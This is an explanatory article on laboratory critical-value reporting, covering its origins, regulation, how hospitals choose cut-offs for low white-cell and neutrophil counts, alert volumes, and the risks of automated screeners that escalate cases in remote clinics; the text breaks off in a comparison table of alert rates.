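# Critical-value alerts, alarm fatigue and automated screeners that escalate cases in remote settings

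## What is a critical value, and what does a laboratory do with one?

A critical value is a laboratory test result that suggests a patient's life is in danger unless someone acts promptly. Laboratory staff telephone the result to a nurse or doctor, often with a target of 30 minutes, instead of waiting for someone to find it in the patient's record. The practice began in Los Angeles around 1970, and laboratories in much of the world now follow some version of it. Each laboratory chooses its own cut-offs. If these catch only the most extreme results, the laboratory will miss people who need help. Including less extreme results leads to more calls, many of them about patients in no danger, and clinicians who get too many such calls may respond more slowly.

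Suppose a woman has a routine blood count ten days after a round of chemotherapy, and the analyser measures 0.8 × 10⁹ white blood cells per litre (800 per microlitre). Most healthy adults have between about 4 and 11 × 10⁹ per litre. Doctors call a count below the normal range leukopenia.

Neutrophils are white blood cells that defend the body against infection by engulfing and killing bacteria and fungi. They live only briefly in the blood, so the bone marrow has to keep making them. Chemotherapy interrupts the supply because it kills dividing cells. A patient with very few neutrophils can go from a slight fever to septic shock within hours. The usual signs of infection may never appear, since pus, for example, consists largely of dead neutrophils. Prompt antibiotics can prevent the worst outcomes.

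The total white count is therefore only a rough guide. The absolute neutrophil count (ANC) is the total multiplied by the share of white cells that are neutrophils. The risk of serious infection climbs steeply when the ANC is below about 0.5. If neutrophils make up 70% of this woman's total of 0.8, her ANC is 0.56; if they make up 10%, it is 0.08, and she is in far more danger.

### From the analyser to the bedside

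A computer compares the figure of 0.8 with a critical limit, the numerical cut-off beyond which the laboratory treats a result as a critical value. *Critical values in laboratory medicine* (Higgins, 2011) describes how the laboratory's information system at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston flags these results automatically. People used their judgement earlier, when they chose the limit, so the comparison requires none. At Rush Medical Laboratories, according to its *Critical Values*, attending physicians and the heads of the hospital's critical and emergency care units agreed on the limits, the laboratory's director approved them, and bench staff must now follow them.

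The technologist, the trained worker who runs the analyser, next judges whether the number is real. A clotted or mislabelled sample can make a healthy person look gravely ill. Main Line Health's *Critical Values* describes a laboratory that repeats every critical test before reporting it. At a large Chinese teaching hospital, according to *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital*, the technician either repeats the test or inspects the specimen and looks up the patient's earlier results. Re-testing is widespread, though perhaps not universal. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals*, a survey of staff in Kuwait, found that 91.3% of respondents reported re-testing before verification. Gerald Kost, a pathologist at the University of California, Davis, told the trade magazine MLO in about 2009 that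 a technologist must verify a critical result even in an automated laboratory.

Our patient's technologist runs the sample again, gets 0.8 again, sees that last week's count was already falling, and picks up the telephone.

Different people answer these calls. A 2002 survey of 623 US laboratories by Howanitz and colleagues, which Higgins reviews, found that registered nurses took 38% of the calls, ward clerks or office staff 32.5%, and the doctor who had ordered the test only 8.6%. In later surveys, doctors took the call more often. A call took six minutes on average for a patient in hospital and 14 for an outpatient, and in about 5% of cases the laboratory gave up without reaching anyone. Massachusetts General did fairly well by comparison, with half of its results reaching the patient's location within nine minutes, although slow outpatient calls raised the average to 22. At the Chinese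 hospital, technicians call an outpatient or a relative first, and the doctor only if that fails.

The person who takes the call reads the result back so the caller can catch a misheard number or name. The caller then records who spoke to whom, when, and what they said.

Patients can be seriously harmed when a laboratory fails to reach their doctor. Higgins describes a 54-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin whose evening test showed that his blood was clotting dangerously slowly. The technologist telephoned at once, but the doctor was out of town and the call reached only his answering service. A request for follow-up the next morning came to nothing, and someone eventually posted the report. The man bled the day after the test and suffered permanent neurological damage. He sued the laboratory and won because it had no acceptable policy for reaching another caregiver when a patient's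 doctor was away.

When the call does get through, the nurse decides how urgently to find a doctor, and the doctor decides what the result means for this patient. That depends on whether she has a fever, whether a count this low was expected on day ten, and whether it is about to recover. The patient may need admission and intravenous antibiotics within the hour, or only a thermometer and instructions to come in if her temperature rises. The technologist could not have made that decision from a blood sample and perhaps some old results, without seeing her.

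### What makes a result critical

The procedure goes back to the death of an unaccompanied man who arrived in a coma at the Los Angeles County–University of Southern California Medical Center in 1969. Dark Daily's *Development of the Critical Values system redefined what STAT means* reproduces the account of George Lundberg, a pathologist there. The man's blood glucose was 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres, less than a tenth of normal. The laboratory sent the result to the ward within two hours, but the doctors were busy with other very sick patients and nobody noticed it until the next morning. By then the brain damage was irreversible, and he died. Lundberg then required laboratory staff to verify such results quickly and telephone a responsible person, without leaving a message. That person had to agree to find a physician able to act.

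Lundberg published his definition of a critical value in 1972. As Higgins quotes it, a critical value represents "a pathophysiological state at such variance with normal as to be life-threatening" without prompt action, and it must also be one "for which some corrective action could be taken". Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *DLMP Critical Values Critical Results List* still carries this definition, with a note that critical limits need not match the edges of the normal range. Requiring a possible remedy excludes alarming results that no treatment can help. It also makes the definition depend partly on place, because a village may be a flight away from antibiotics that a city hospital keeps on site.

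Higgins explains that laboratory staff make the decision to hurry a critical value, applying a preset limit without knowing the patient's condition. This differs from an urgent or "STAT" test, which a doctor asks the laboratory to hurry because the patient already looks ill. The laboratory reports a STAT result fast even if it is normal.

In the more common usage, which Higgins follows, a "critical limit" is the cut-off and a "critical value" is any result beyond it, so 0.8 is a critical value wherever the lower limit is 1.0. Osher and Kost (2026), in *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, instead use "critical limit" for numerical thresholds and "critical value" for results that are not numbers, such as a positive rapid test for COVID-19.

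Laboratories have not always agreed on whether a low white count is a critical value. Lundberg's original list, as Dark Daily gives it, included platelets and haemoglobin but no white cell count. By 2002 almost all the laboratories in the Howanitz survey had added it. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Critical and Urgent Values & Results* now lists an outpatient white count below 1.01 as "urgent", a tier below "critical". For newborns the limit is 4.0. Staff there report critical results within 30 minutes and try to report urgent ones within about two hours, with no more than one call every 24 hours for a low white count. Our patient's 0.8 would get her doctor a call that afternoon, but staff would report a dangerously low potassium first.

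### Measuring how good a flag is

Any cut-off or device that flags people will flag some wrongly and miss others. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose a portable device screens 1,000 people, and a full laboratory count later shows that 20 of them have an ANC below 0.5.

| | ANC below 0.5 | ANC 0.5 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Device does not flag | 2 | 931 | 933 |
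| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

A device can thus be right about 95% of the people without the condition and still be wrong in nearly three out of four alerts, because those people far outnumber the people who have it. PPV depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. If 200 of 1,000 chemotherapy patients had an ANC below 0.5, the same device would flag 180 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, and its PPV would be 82%.

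The table measures whether the device finds a low count, but a clinician cares whether the patient is in danger. Some people with a low count are not in danger, so even a perfectly accurate count can lead to a needless alarm.

### What the rules require

In the United States, federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require a laboratory to immediately alert whoever requested a test when the result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition (Code of Federal Regulations, section 493.1291(g), 2011). The section sets no numeric thresholds. Each laboratory must put its own in its procedure manual, along with its protocol for reporting critical values (Code of Federal Regulations, *Analytic Systems*, text current to August 2026). The manual requirement applies to laboratories that do "nonwaived" testing, meaning tests too complex for the law's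 exemption for simple ones, so it doesn't cover a site that runs only exempt devices.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, leaves just as much to local choice. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a hospital to write down its definition of a critical result, who reports it to whom, and how long that may take, and then to check whether its staff report on time. The same rule applies to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

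Outside the United States, the usual reference is ISO 15189, a standard last revised in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). It covers the call in more detail. Staff must notify the user or another authorised person as soon as relevant, document the time, the people, the result and any difficulty in getting through, and have an escalation procedure for when the responsible person cannot be found. The laboratory again defines its own limits, which must reflect the patients it serves and the risk to them, and it must record its reasons. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* reports that pathologists and clinicians at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok meet every one to two years to set the thresholds, because accrediting bodies offer no standard ones.

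A laboratory can set its own critical limits, but it has to follow them. Higgins describes an infant with a blood glucose of 302 milligrams per decilitre, tested by a laboratory whose written upper limit was 250. Staff had unofficially switched to 500, which was closer to what most hospitals used, so nobody telephoned the result. The child died days later of complications of diabetes. The limit of 500 might well have been defensible if the laboratory had formally adopted it, but the laboratory had broken its own policy, and the hospital settled with the family.

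### Automating the call, and automating the decision

Laboratories have long tried to speed up the telephone step. Liebow, Derzon and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of Automated Notification and Customer Service Call Centers*, reviewed nine studies for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They recommended call centres, where dedicated staff make the calls. At one US health system, the share of calls completed within 30 minutes rose from 50% to 95.5%. They made no recommendation for or against automated messages to pagers and mobile phones. All four studies of such messages reported faster communication, but the reviewers rated only one of them as good. They estimated that a call centre would be faster than ordinary manual reporting about 89% of the time, and that an automated message would be faster than manual reporting about 62% of the time. These figures measure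 speed among hospital inpatients, not survival. Automated messages also need a clinician who acknowledges receipt and staff who can still do the job by hand when the technology fails, according to the CDC's summary of the review, *Effective practices for the timely and accurate reporting*.

In all of those systems, a machine delivered the message and a clinician decided how to respond. ISO goes somewhat further and allows a laboratory to automate the review and release of results, provided that it validates the criteria beforehand, the staff responsible for releasing results understand those criteria, and someone can suspend the system quickly. Even then, the laboratory releases only a result, and a clinician still decides on treatment.

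An automated screener is a device or program that tests or assesses people and flags some of them without a specialist reading each case. It has authority to escalate if its alert can start a referral, transfer or treatment without a specialist approving that case. Such a screener is most attractive in a remote setting, meaning a place of care with no specialist or full laboratory on site, where transfer is slow or costly.

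If the woman with the count of 0.8 were in such a place, a portable counter would measure a drop of her blood, software would compare the count with a cut-off, and the alert would book an evacuation flight. The measurement and comparison would be the same as before, but no technologist would have repeated the test or looked up last week's count, and no one would have phoned a colleague who could ask whether the result made sense. No doctor would have asked about fever or considered whether she could safely stay where she was. A health worker might be with her, but the flight would not depend on a specialist's opinion.

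People make the remaining judgement in advance, when they choose the cut-off and decide what an alert can trigger. Even well-equipped hospitals have often not written these decisions down for bedside tests. Of the 417 US hospitals whose notification lists Osher and Kost collected, only 94 listed any critical limits or values for such tests, though some of the others may apply their laboratory limits at the bedside.

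## How is the cut-off for severe leukopenia chosen?

Laboratories do not agree on a cut-off for severe leukopenia. In the critical-value lists that hospitals have used in recent years, the lower limit for the total white count ranges from 0.5 to 4.0, and some laboratories set no such limit because they use the neutrophil count instead. These lists are the obvious source of a cut-off for anyone programming an automated screener.

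The best basis for a laboratory's cut-off is, in principle, research on what happened to patients with different white-cell counts. Failing that, the laboratory can ask the clinicians who will take the calls at what count they would change a patient's treatment. It can also adopt a professional body's recommendation, copy the limit most other laboratories use, or keep its existing one. In practice, laboratories rely heavily on the last two.

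### Where laboratories get their numbers

*What Alert Thresholds Should Be Used to Identify Critical Risk Results* (Campbell et al., 2016) reviews papers published from 1995 to 2014 on common blood tests in adults. In 70% of the papers, the alert limits were set by a single institution for its own use. Another 18% contained limits from surveys of laboratories or clinicians. Six professional bodies had recommended starter lists, and pathologists had worked with clinicians on three of them. Across all the tests, the review found nine studies of patient outcomes.

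Almost half of the papers (46%) referred to one or both of two American surveys from the early 1990s. Campbell and colleagues also found that limits in North America, Europe and Asia were similar. This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because laboratories that copy the same two surveys will agree even if the surveys were wrong. Lam, Ajzner and colleagues (2016), in *Critical risk results*, suspect that something similar happened with the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. Laboratories in Britain, the United States and Australasia all centre on an upper limit of 15 milligrams per litre, probably because many took it from a single source.

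Laboratories often claim better support for their limits than they have. In a European survey of 871 laboratories, about two-thirds named "published literature" as a source of their limits. In an earlier survey of 94 British laboratories, only two quoted any literature. Lam and colleagues also report that 48% of the European laboratories had consulted clinicians about their lists, including 88% of those in the Netherlands. Consultation can change a list a great deal. When one Canadian laboratory showed its limits to the hospital's physicians, they accepted only 36% of the adult limits unchanged.

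A limit chosen by clinicians can still be far from the point of danger. At a kidney hospital in Multan, Pakistan, ward physicians draft the list of critical values, and department heads, nursing supervisors and administrators review it. In *Critical insights*, Haji, Rahim and colleagues (2026) report that the resulting lower limit for the total white count is 4.0, which is roughly the bottom of the normal range. The hospital may have chosen this limit because transplant patients take drugs that suppress the bone marrow, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

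### Why outcome studies have not settled the question

To choose a limit, a laboratory would ideally know how likely a patient with a count of 0.8 is to die or become gravely ill if nobody calls. Hospital records show how many such patients died, but many of them had leukaemia or were already septic, and would have been in danger at a higher count too. The underlying illness affects both the test result and the outcome, a problem called confounding. None of the nine outcome studies in the 2016 review dealt with it. Lam and colleagues explain that researchers can't run a randomised trial because they would have to randomly assign people to have dangerous blood results.

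The distortion can be large. Researchers have studied high potassium, which can stop the heart, more closely than most critical values. In one five-year study, 890 patients with a diagnosis of high potassium died, but the researchers found only four deaths in which potassium had been above 6.3 millimoles per litre within the previous eight hours and nothing else was a likely cause.

Even good mortality data may show no obvious cut-off. Another five-year study, covering 165,066 hospital admissions, found that 2.5% of patients died within 48 hours of a potassium result of 5.8 to 5.9, compared with 2.7% at 6.0 to 6.1, 3.2% at 6.2 to 6.3, and 3.9% above 6.4. The researchers judged 6.2 a suitable limit, and it may well be, but deaths rise gradually on either side of it. Lam and colleagues describe studies in which mortality begins to rise while potassium is still in the normal range, so a laboratory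 that phoned at the first sign of extra risk would be phoning about healthy people.

Someone therefore has to decide how much risk justifies a call. Researchers using an intensive care database set their limits where a model predicted a 90% chance of death, which for sodium meant below 123 or above 153 millimoles per litre. Most doctors would presumably want a call at a lower risk than that.

*White cell count in the normal range and short-term and long-term mortality*, which uses electronic health records from England and New Zealand, provides some large-scale evidence that a low total white count is associated with death. Among the English patients, those with a total below 2.95 died at 5.61 times the rate of those between 6.25 and 7.25, after adjustment for other differences. This supports treating a low count as a warning. It is little help in choosing between cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.5,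 because the lowest group combines people at 2.9 with people at 0.2, and the death rate includes both deaths from infection and deaths from whatever lowered the count.

### The Australasian method

Craig Campbell, who led the 2016 review, later proposed a six-step method for choosing limits using the existing evidence. His doctoral thesis, Campbell (2020), describes the method, which a working party of pathologists and clinical biochemists from Australia and New Zealand tried on high potassium.

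1. Review the literature. The working party had 62 papers with upper limits between 5.5 and 7.0, and a median of 6.2.
2. Grade the evidence. Outcome studies rank first, followed by professional recommendations, surveys, and limits from individual laboratories. Within each grade, a limit ranks higher if laboratory staff and clinicians chose it together. Only three of the 62 papers were outcome studies.
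3. Analyse the risk. The working party asked what harm the result might lead to, how likely and how severe it was, how quickly treatment had to start, and whether an ordinary report would leave the patient in danger.
4. Check whether the number means the same thing everywhere. Potassium reads higher in serum than in plasma, for instance, and young babies naturally have more of it, so they needed a separate limit.
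5. Estimate how many calls the limit will produce.
6. Ask the clinicians. Of 79 who answered the question about older children and adults, 57 agreed with 6.2.

This method requires a laboratory to write down why it chose a number, so a clinician who disagrees can see which step to challenge. Campbell notes that existing starter lists mostly rest on expert opinion, so laboratories find them hard to defend to a doctor with a different opinion. For low white counts, however, the second step would have few outcome studies to grade, and the third would be difficult because a patient's risk depends heavily on things the laboratory doesn't measure.

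### How the limits have moved since 1990

The best record of actual practice is Gerald Kost's 1990 survey of 92 US medical centres, one of the first of its kind. The median lower limit for the total white count was 2.0, and individual hospitals' limits ranged from 1 to 5. A limit of 5 is inside the normal range, so a hospital using it would have treated some healthy people as emergencies.

When Kost's group collected the lists of 26 university hospitals in 2023, the median had fallen to 1.25, with a range of 0.5 to 2.0. About 31% of the lists also had a limit for the ANC, with a median of 0.5. In a follow-up, *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation*, Shah, Dohner and colleagues (2025) gathered 50 lists and found a median of 1.4 for the total, with the same range. Of these lists, 34% had an ANC limit, with a median of 0.5 and a range of 0.3 to 1.0.

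The surveys don't establish that hospitals learned counts between 1.4 and 2.0 are safer than they had thought. Shah and colleagues drew their lists from university hospitals, major trauma centres, centres of excellence and highly ranked hospitals, which probably treat more cancer patients than the average hospital of 1990 and are more used to very low counts. Hospitals may also have lowered their limits to reduce the number of calls. Shah and colleagues suggest that call volume influences the limits for glucose, and it could easily influence those for white counts too.

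Surveys can also turn common practice into a recommendation. Keng, De La Salle and colleagues surveyed laboratories in 2014 for the International Council for Standardization in Haematology, and 666 responded, 499 of them completely (*Standardization of haematology critical results management in adults*, 2016). For each blood count, they recommended the mode, the limit that the most laboratories used. This is a sensible way to reduce variation. But the most common limit may still be a minority choice, and if laboratories originally chose it for poor reasons, the recommendation will spread it further.

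Specialist committees of Britain's Royal College of Pathologists drafted suggested limits, which the College put out for consultation in 2025 and published in final form in May 2026. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) suggests an urgent call when neutrophils are below 0.5 and gives no lower limit for the total white count. The call is unnecessary if the department already knows the patient and has seen a similar result in the past seven days. The list is meant as a starting point for negotiation with local clinicians. None of the document's four references is a study of blood counts, so its limit of 0.5 is expert opinion.

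The College's limit for haemoglobin varies with the type of anaemia. Croal and Godber suggest a call below 50 grams per litre if the red cells are unusually small or large, but below 70 if they are normal in size, since that might mean blood loss or bone marrow failure. The laboratory can measure the size of red cells, but it has no similar way to tell how dangerous a low neutrophil count is, and the College uses one neutrophil limit for everybody.

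Synnovis runs laboratories for several large London hospitals, and its *Communication of abnormal results in BSL Haematology* (2025) gives a source for almost every limit. For neutrophils at or below 0.5, the source is the College's previous recommendations, from 2017, together with the agreement of senior haematologists at the hospitals it serves. In an earlier list, Synnovis also asked staff to phone a total white cell count below 2.0 as an urgent but non-critical result. The current list, *Abnormal Results for Communication in Routine Haematology* (2026), drops the lower limit for the total count.

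### One patient on eight lists

Other hospitals have kept the total or use both counts. *Haematology Critical limits for telephoning* (Gofur, 2021) lists the limits at the London Clinic, a private hospital, as 1.0 for the total and 0.5 for neutrophils. A Chicago hospital's *critical value list* has the same two limits but applies the neutrophil limit only when the total is above 1.0. Saolta's *Critical Alert Values for Phoning in Haematology* (2026), from the west of Ireland, has a neutrophil limit of 1.0, twice the College's figure, but no limit for a low total.

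Some American hospitals have separate rules for cancer patients. Under Yale New Haven Hospital's *Critical Results*, last updated in 2019, staff call the doctor if the total white-cell count is below 1.5 for most patients, but only if it is 0.7 or below for patients at its cancer hospital. Its neutrophil limit of 0.5 applies only in the emergency department. In Colorado, UCHealth's *Critical Values Table* (2019) keeps the 1.5 limit for cancer and liver patients and adds a neutrophil limit of 1.0, but staff phone these results only in certain circumstances, such as the first time one appears. Michigan Medicine Laboratories' *Critical Value Policy* (2024) has no lower limit for the total count, and its neutrophil limit of 0.5 applies to outpatients but not inpatients.

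In the earlier example, a woman's total white cell count was 0.8 ten days after chemotherapy, and her ANC was either 0.56 or 0.08, depending on her share of neutrophils. We assume here that she is a cancer outpatient and that this is her first low result.

| List | Lower limit that applies to her | Call if ANC is 0.56? | Call if ANC is 0.08? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haji and colleagues (Multan) | Total below 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
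| UCHealth | Total below 1.5, or ANC below 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gofur (London Clinic) | Total 1.0, or ANC 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| *critical value list* (Chicago) | Total below 1.0, or ANC below 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Saolta | ANC below 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Synnovis | ANC 0.5 or below | No | Yes |
| Michigan Medicine Laboratories | ANC below 0.5 | No | Yes |
| YNHH | Total 0.7 or below | No | No |

The last row shows that the Yale list, taken literally, would not have required a call to her doctor even when she had almost no neutrophils. The hospital's limit for cancer patients is less than half its limit for everyone else, even though they are among the people most at risk from a low count.

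These limits may depend partly on how much the doctor already knows. An oncologist who gave chemotherapy ten days ago expects a very low count, has probably told the patient what to do about a fever, and may be looking at the results anyway. A total white count of 1.2 in someone who came in with a sore throat would surprise the doctor and might change the diagnosis. Michigan's exemption for inpatients makes sense on the same grounds, because their doctors usually see daily counts. If so, the limits are hard to apply in a place where no doctor is following the patient.

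### Why a single number fits badly

The link between low neutrophil counts and infection is fairly well established. In 1966 Gerald Bodey and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published a study that tracked neutrophil counts and infections in people with acute leukaemia. Infections became more frequent as counts fell below about 1.0, and were most frequent below 0.1. The longer a patient's count stayed low, the more likely an infection became. Doctors call a low neutrophil count neutropenia, and still commonly describe it as severe when the ANC is below 0.5. But the risk in Bodey's patients rose gradually as counts fell, with no sudden jump at 0.5. Leukaemia also weakens immunity in other ways, so the same count may be less dangerous in someone without it.

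Guidance on treating cancer patients is based on more than the current count. The Infectious Diseases Society of America's 2010 guideline on fever and neutropenia covers patients whose ANC is below 0.5 or expected to fall below it within 48 hours. It defines fever as a single temperature of at least 38.3°C, or 38.0°C lasting an hour. Patients are at high risk if their ANC is likely to stay at 0.1 or below for more than a week. Under this guideline, a woman with a fever and an ANC of 0.9 six days after chemotherapy may need antibiotics immediately, while a woman with an ANC of 0.4 who feels well and is recovering may not. A laboratory that phones only about counts below 0.5 would report the second woman but not the first.

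The cause of the low count also matters. *The European Guidelines on Diagnosis and Management of Neutropenia in Adults* describes causes that range from benign conditions to disorders that can develop into leukaemia. According to Queensland Health's *Neutropenia (isolated)*, referral advice that covers children, most cases in which only the neutrophils are low follow an infection or a drug and usually resolve within two weeks. If an examination finds signs of sepsis in a patient whose count is below 1.0, the patient should go to an emergency department. Otherwise, a family doctor can monitor the patient closely.

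Some healthy people have low counts all their lives. People whose red blood cells lack a surface protein called the Duffy antigen have a blood type known as Duffy-null. They tend to have fewer neutrophils but do not get more infections. The type is common in people of African and some Middle Eastern ancestry, probably because it protects against one form of malaria. East and North Hertfordshire NHS Trust (2026) advises family doctors that the normal neutrophil range is 0.9 to 4.2 for African men and 1.3 to 3.7 for African women, and that the range for Afro-Caribbean men starts at 1.2. Queensland Health considers counts of 1.0 to 1.5 common in people of African and Middle Eastern origin, and says they need no assessment unless they are new or accompany other warning signs.

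This affects some limits far more than others. A neutrophil limit of 0.5 is well below all of these ranges and should rarely flag a healthy person. Saolta's limit of 1.0 falls within the range for African men, so some of them would prompt a call while healthy. Multan's limit of 4.0 for the total white-cell count would probably flag many more people. A laboratory could set a lower limit for patients of African ancestry, but many of them are not Duffy-null. A blood-group test can identify those who are. For most patients, an earlier count taken when they were well would be nearly as useful.

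### Total count or neutrophil count?

Infection risk depends on the absolute neutrophil count (ANC), so a cut-off for the total white cell count works only as well as that total predicts the ANC. The ANC is below 0.5 whenever the neutrophils' share of the white cells is less than 0.5 divided by the total.

| Total white count | ANC is below 0.5 if neutrophils make up less than |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 12.5% |
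| 2.0 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

In healthy adults, neutrophils usually make up between 40% and 75% of white cells. If the total is 0.5 or less, the ANC is almost certain to be under 0.5, so a laboratory hardly needs to check. But the total is a poor guide to the ANC at 1.4, the median limit in the 2025 survey. With that limit, a laboratory would call about a patient with a total of 1.3 and 60% neutrophils, whose ANC is 0.78, but not about one with a total of 2.0 and 20% neutrophils, whose ANC is 0.4.

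The total count can be much more misleading than this. A few drugs, including the antipsychotic clozapine and some thyroid medicines, occasionally eliminate the neutrophils but largely spare the other white cells. Someone with a total of 3.5 and 5% neutrophils has an ANC of 0.175. Of the limits for the total in these lists, only Multan's would flag this patient, and it would also flag everyone else whose total is slightly below normal.

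The total does have practical advantages. Even simple analysers measure it, and staff can report it before anyone has sorted the white cells by type. Sorting is also difficult when there are few cells. If a technologist examines 100 white cells under a microscope and finds 60 neutrophils, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70% through chance alone. With a total of 0.8, that puts the ANC between 0.40 and 0.56, which could be on either side of a limit of 0.5. Machines reduce this error by counting far more cells, but very low counts often need a human check. A low total can also reveal a shortage of lymphocytes (white cells that help fight viruses), which an ANC limit would miss.

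On balance, the ANC is the better basis for the cut-off, because it is closer to the cause of the danger and treatment guidelines already use it. The Chicago list offers a sensible compromise. Its staff can phone immediately when the total is below 1.0, and above that the decision depends on the ANC. This leads to some extra calls about patients such as the woman with a total of 0.8 and an ANC of 0.56, but that seems acceptable if staff don't have to wait for the ANC. A device that can't distinguish neutrophils from other white cells can't apply this rule, and no cut-off for the total can make up for the missing ANC.

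### What an outcome-based limit would need

A proper study would record the total white cell count and the ANC from the same sample, earlier counts, the reason for the low count, the patient's temperature, the time of the first antibiotic dose and, ideally, whether the patient was Duffy-null. The outcome should be serious infection or death within a few days, since a death from cancer months later is weak evidence about whether a phone call was worthwhile.

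They would also have to separate the danger of a low count from the effect of the call. A count below a hospital's current limit leads to a call and, often, prompt treatment. If the patients then do well, the count will look safer than it is, and a hospital that lowered its limit on that evidence could end the calls that had protected them.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a call by comparing patients just above and just below a hospital's limit. If staff phone about white-cell counts below 1.0, for example, patients at 0.95 and 1.05 should be about equally ill, since ordinary measurement error could put a patient on either side. Staff would phone only about those at 0.95, so any clear difference in outcomes would probably be due to the call. The result would apply only to counts near 1.0, so researchers would need hospitals with different limits to study other counts.

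A randomised trial may also be possible. It could assign hospitals at random to a limit of 1.0 or 1.5, both already in use, which would avoid Lam and colleagues' ethical objection to inducing dangerous results. The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. Suppose, to take invented rates, that 4% of patients with counts between the two limits develop a serious infection without a call and 3% do with one. A trial would need about 5,300 such patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. A single hospital would take many years to see that many, but a national network of laboratories might manage it.

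Even then, the best limit would depend on how long treatment takes to reach the patient. A woman with an ANC of 0.9 that is still falling can safely wait at home if she lives 20 minutes from a hospital and owns a thermometer. If the nearest intravenous antibiotics are a day away by air, somebody has to decide about moving her before her ANC reaches 0.5 and before she has a fever. A limit that worked well in a city could therefore trigger an alert too late in a remote clinic, even for otherwise identical patients.

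## How many alerts does a cut-off produce?

Raising a limit to trigger alerts earlier also produces more of them. The increase is hard to predict from the limit alone, because two laboratories with the same limit can make very different numbers of calls. They test different patients, test them more or less often, and have different rules about phoning a second time.

In an invented example, family doctors send a laboratory 1,000 blood counts from 1,000 people, and two have a total white cell count below 1.0. A cancer ward also sends 1,000 counts, from 50 patients tested daily for 20 days. Thirty of the patients stay below 1.0 for ten days each, giving 300 low results. If the laboratory phones about every result below 1.0, it makes two calls to the family doctors and 300 to the ward. If it phones only about each patient's first low result, the calls to the ward fall to 30.

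When a laboratory moves its limit, the change in calls depends on how many results lie close to it. Laboratories usually define the normal range as the middle 95% of healthy people, so a limit at the bottom of that range flags about 25 of every 1,000 healthy people tested. The limit of 4.0 that Haji and colleagues report from Multan is near the bottom of that range. Very few healthy people have counts below 2.0, so a laboratory that mostly serves family doctors would avoid few additional calls by setting its limit below that. On a transplant ward, where a count of 0.1 may be ordinary, even a limit of 0.5 produces many calls.

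Some hospitals therefore set different limits for different groups of patients. MultiCare Yakima Memorial's *Laboratory Critical Values* lists a lower limit for the total white count of 2.0 for outpatients and 0.2 for inpatients.

### Emory's 2007 revision

*Critical values—looking closely at calls, cutoffs* (Karen Lusky, 2008) describes a project at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta that recorded what happened to calls when the limits changed. Emory's two core laboratories were flagging about 3,000 critical values a week. Technologists phoned about 1,500 of them because, for every test except potassium and glucose, staff did not phone again until the patient had had a normal result on that test.

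Corinne Fantz, who co-directed the laboratories, and her team found that eight tests accounted for 93% of the calls. They compared Emory's limits for those tests with two national surveys and the limits at six other academic centres, and found that most of Emory's were more cautious. The team took its proposals to the hospital's medical practice committee, and the laboratories finished the changeover in June 2007.

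| Test | Old limit | New limit | Calls a week before | Calls a week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total white cell count (10⁹/L) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 117 | 65 |
| Platelets (10⁹/L) | 50 | 25 | 134 | 42 |
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 81 | 66 | 202 | 33 |
| Low calcium (mg/dL) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 64 | 22 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 50 and 400 | 45 and 450 | 78 | 51 |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage (ng/mL) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 167 | 43 |

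Haematocrit is the share of blood volume that red cells take up. Lowering its alert limit from 25% to 20% eliminated more than 320 further calls a week.

A change of 0.5 in the white count limit removed 44% of the white cell calls. Calls about low counts probably fell by more, because the totals seem to include calls about counts above 50, a limit Emory did not change. Haemoglobin calls fell by 84%. Many hospital patients are moderately anaemic, and the old limit was in the middle of their range of haemoglobin values.

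Together the reductions total more than 820 calls a week, over half the original load, although some of the haemoglobin and haematocrit calls must have been about the same patient. Emory estimated that this freed almost two full-time technologists. At 40 hours a week each, that is a little under six minutes per call, close to the average for inpatients in the 2002 US survey.

Lusky's article reports no patient outcomes. The new limit ended 52 white cell calls a week about people with totals between 2.0 and 2.5, most of whom were probably in no immediate danger. But a patient with a total of 2.2 and 20% neutrophils has an ANC of 0.44, and under the new limit nobody would phone about that total. Counting such patients would have required pulling the neutrophil counts and following the charts for a few days.

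The committee rejected the laboratory's proposal to reduce the lower limit for potassium from 3.0 to 2.7 millimoles per litre, because Emory had many outpatients and the committee feared missing people just above the new limit. The emergency department was happy to lose its troponin calls. The low troponin limit had been delaying the results it marked as urgent, because software could release an ordinary result in three minutes on average, while a critical one had to wait for a technologist to make and document the call, which took 30 minutes on average.

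### Alert rates in Hangzhou, Bangkok and Barcelona

Hospitals often report their alert rate as the share of tests that produce a critical value. These shares often aren't comparable, since each depends on which tests a hospital puts on its list. The table uses figures from three large teaching hospitals: Siriraj in Bangkok, Bellvitge near Barcelona, and the First Affiliated Hospital in Hangzhou, whose checks on critical results were mentioned earlier. The count of alerts at Bellvitge comes from *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* (Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues, 2018).

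| | Siriraj, January 2018 | Bellvitge, January–June 2017 | Hangzhou, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a critical limit | 253,537 | 871,634 | about 3,170,000 |
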